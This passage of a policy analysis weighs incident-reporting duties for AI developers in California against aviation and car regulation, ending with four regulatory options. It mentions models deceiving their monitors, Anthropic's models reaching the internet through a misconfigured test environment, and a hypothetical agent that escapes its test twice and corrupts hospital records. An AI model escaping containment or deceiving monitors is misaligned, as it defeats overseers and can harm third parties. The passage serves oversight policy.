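A wider duty could also weaken testing, since a company that runs fewer tests finds fewer incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty applies only when a company assesses its risks, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, companies have reason to skip them or do them badly. They favour minimum requirements and regular reports on unreleased models. They also cite METR's argument that reporting on a schedule removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

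California's plan would add outside evaluators, who may have their own reasons to go easy on a developer. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The state's advisers suggest that officials might assign evaluators to companies, and Anthropic wants evaluators to be paid from a common fund run by the state. Either change would reduce the pressure but would not make a company run tests that no official had thought to require.

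The hardest objection to answer is that agencies might not be able to use the reports they receive. The US car regulator had reports about a deadly ignition switch for a decade without understanding what they showed. If an official needs one hour for each notice and 20 for each full account, California would need one or two people under the lowest workload estimate and 15 under the highest. Few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies can pay them more than government can. The Office of Emergency Services has made a start, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there.

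Secrecy rules make the shortage worse. The office may show reports on companies' internal use of models only to staff with "a specific need to know", according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. This protects trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but it can keep a report from the person best able to interpret it. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with federal agencies, which know more about national security, and with companies that have the same weakness. They note that the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under agreements, so California might learn of some incidents from them.

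### What carries over from other industries

Aviation and nuclear regulators know many of the ways the machines they oversee fail, and when a report names a cracked bracket, every other operator can check the same part. AI failures have few agreed causes, and when a model deceives its monitors, nobody can simply replace the part responsible. A form with a fixed list of causes would therefore work even worse than the car regulator's 24 codes, so developers should describe events in plain words.

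But some AI incidents have ordinary causes. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment, and other developers can check for the same error without understanding how models think. Warnings about the software, permissions and monitoring around a model should apply across companies, much as warnings about aircraft parts do.

AI developers also replace models quickly. The NTSB often waits years for a change it has recommended, and in that time a developer may retire a model and train several more. Early notice is therefore more valuable, and lengthy recommendations about a single model are less so. An old report can still be useful if the next model is trained with the same method or runs in the same test environment.

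Aviation authorities can look for patterns in thousands of reports from hundreds of operators. California has perhaps a dozen developers, too few to estimate much from the totals, and anyone in the industry might guess which company an anonymous report described. But one official could phone every developer in an afternoon, so a warning system could be quick and cheap.

The biggest difference is that many AI incidents happen inside a company before it releases the model. A crash leaves wreckage and an amputation leaves a hospital record, but an agent that escapes a test environment and returns may leave evidence only in the company's logs. Regulators would then have no independent record to measure under-reporting against.

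Embedded evaluators could help the state estimate what share of incidents a developer reports. Suppose they searched a sample of logs and found 20 reportable incidents, 12 of which the developer had reported. The state could estimate that the developer reports about 60 percent of incidents, if the sample was representative and the developer didn't know which logs the evaluators would search. The state would need the evaluators' unredacted findings to make this comparison, and California's plan would let evaluators send them.

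### Four options

In a hypothetical case, an agent escapes from an internal test on day 0 and harms nobody. The company notices on day 2 and restarts the test on day 10 without finding the cause. On day 20 an agent escapes again and corrupts a hospital's records.

If the overseer can only advise, it learns nothing before day 20 unless someone volunteers the information. A narrow reporting duty like California's probably makes no difference, because the first escape injured no one.

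Under a wide duty with a 48-hour first notice, officials learn of the escape by day 4. They can't stop the company from restarting the test, but they can warn other developers and ask whether the company has found the cause, which might embarrass it into waiting. With California's current 15-day limit, the notice could arrive on day 17, a week after the restart, even under a wide duty.

If officials can also investigate and order corrections, they can keep the test shut down until the company finds the cause. But if the test was about to reveal a worse danger, an official who didn't understand the test could delay that discovery for months.

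| Option | When officials learn of the first escape | Can they stop the restart? | Developers' hours per year | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Only if someone volunteers it | No | Almost none | The overseer has nothing to advise on |
| Narrow duty | Probably never | No | Almost none | Reports come only after serious harm |
| Wide duty, short first notice | Day 4 | No | 6,000 | Officials can't interpret the notices, or the company ignores their questions |
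| Wide duty, with power to investigate and order correction | Day 4 | Yes | Up to 46,000 | Officials order the wrong thing, or companies hide more |

The hours come from the lowest version of the estimate, which doesn't include lawyers. The last row adds 400 hours of investigation for each full account.

A wide reporting duty with a short first notice looks worthwhile even without new powers to order repairs, as long as the threshold is clear and the state hires people who can understand the notices. It would cost little and would also help officials warn other developers, which doesn't depend on the reporting company's cooperation after the first notice. The power to order corrections could do more good, but only if the officials using it understand what they are stopping. They could gain some of that understanding by spending a year reading notices and questioning developers, using the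 power only in emergencies during that time.

That delay is risky if models improve as fast as Wiblin fears. He thinks AI systems might do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027, before an ordinary California law could take effect.

California's November plan falls between the last two options. In the invented case, officials would get the notice by day 4, but they probably couldn't use the plan's emergency power to stop the restart, because the first escape had shown no sign of imminent catastrophe. They would have to persuade the company to wait, or show that it had broken one of the new safety standards, which the state hasn't written yet.
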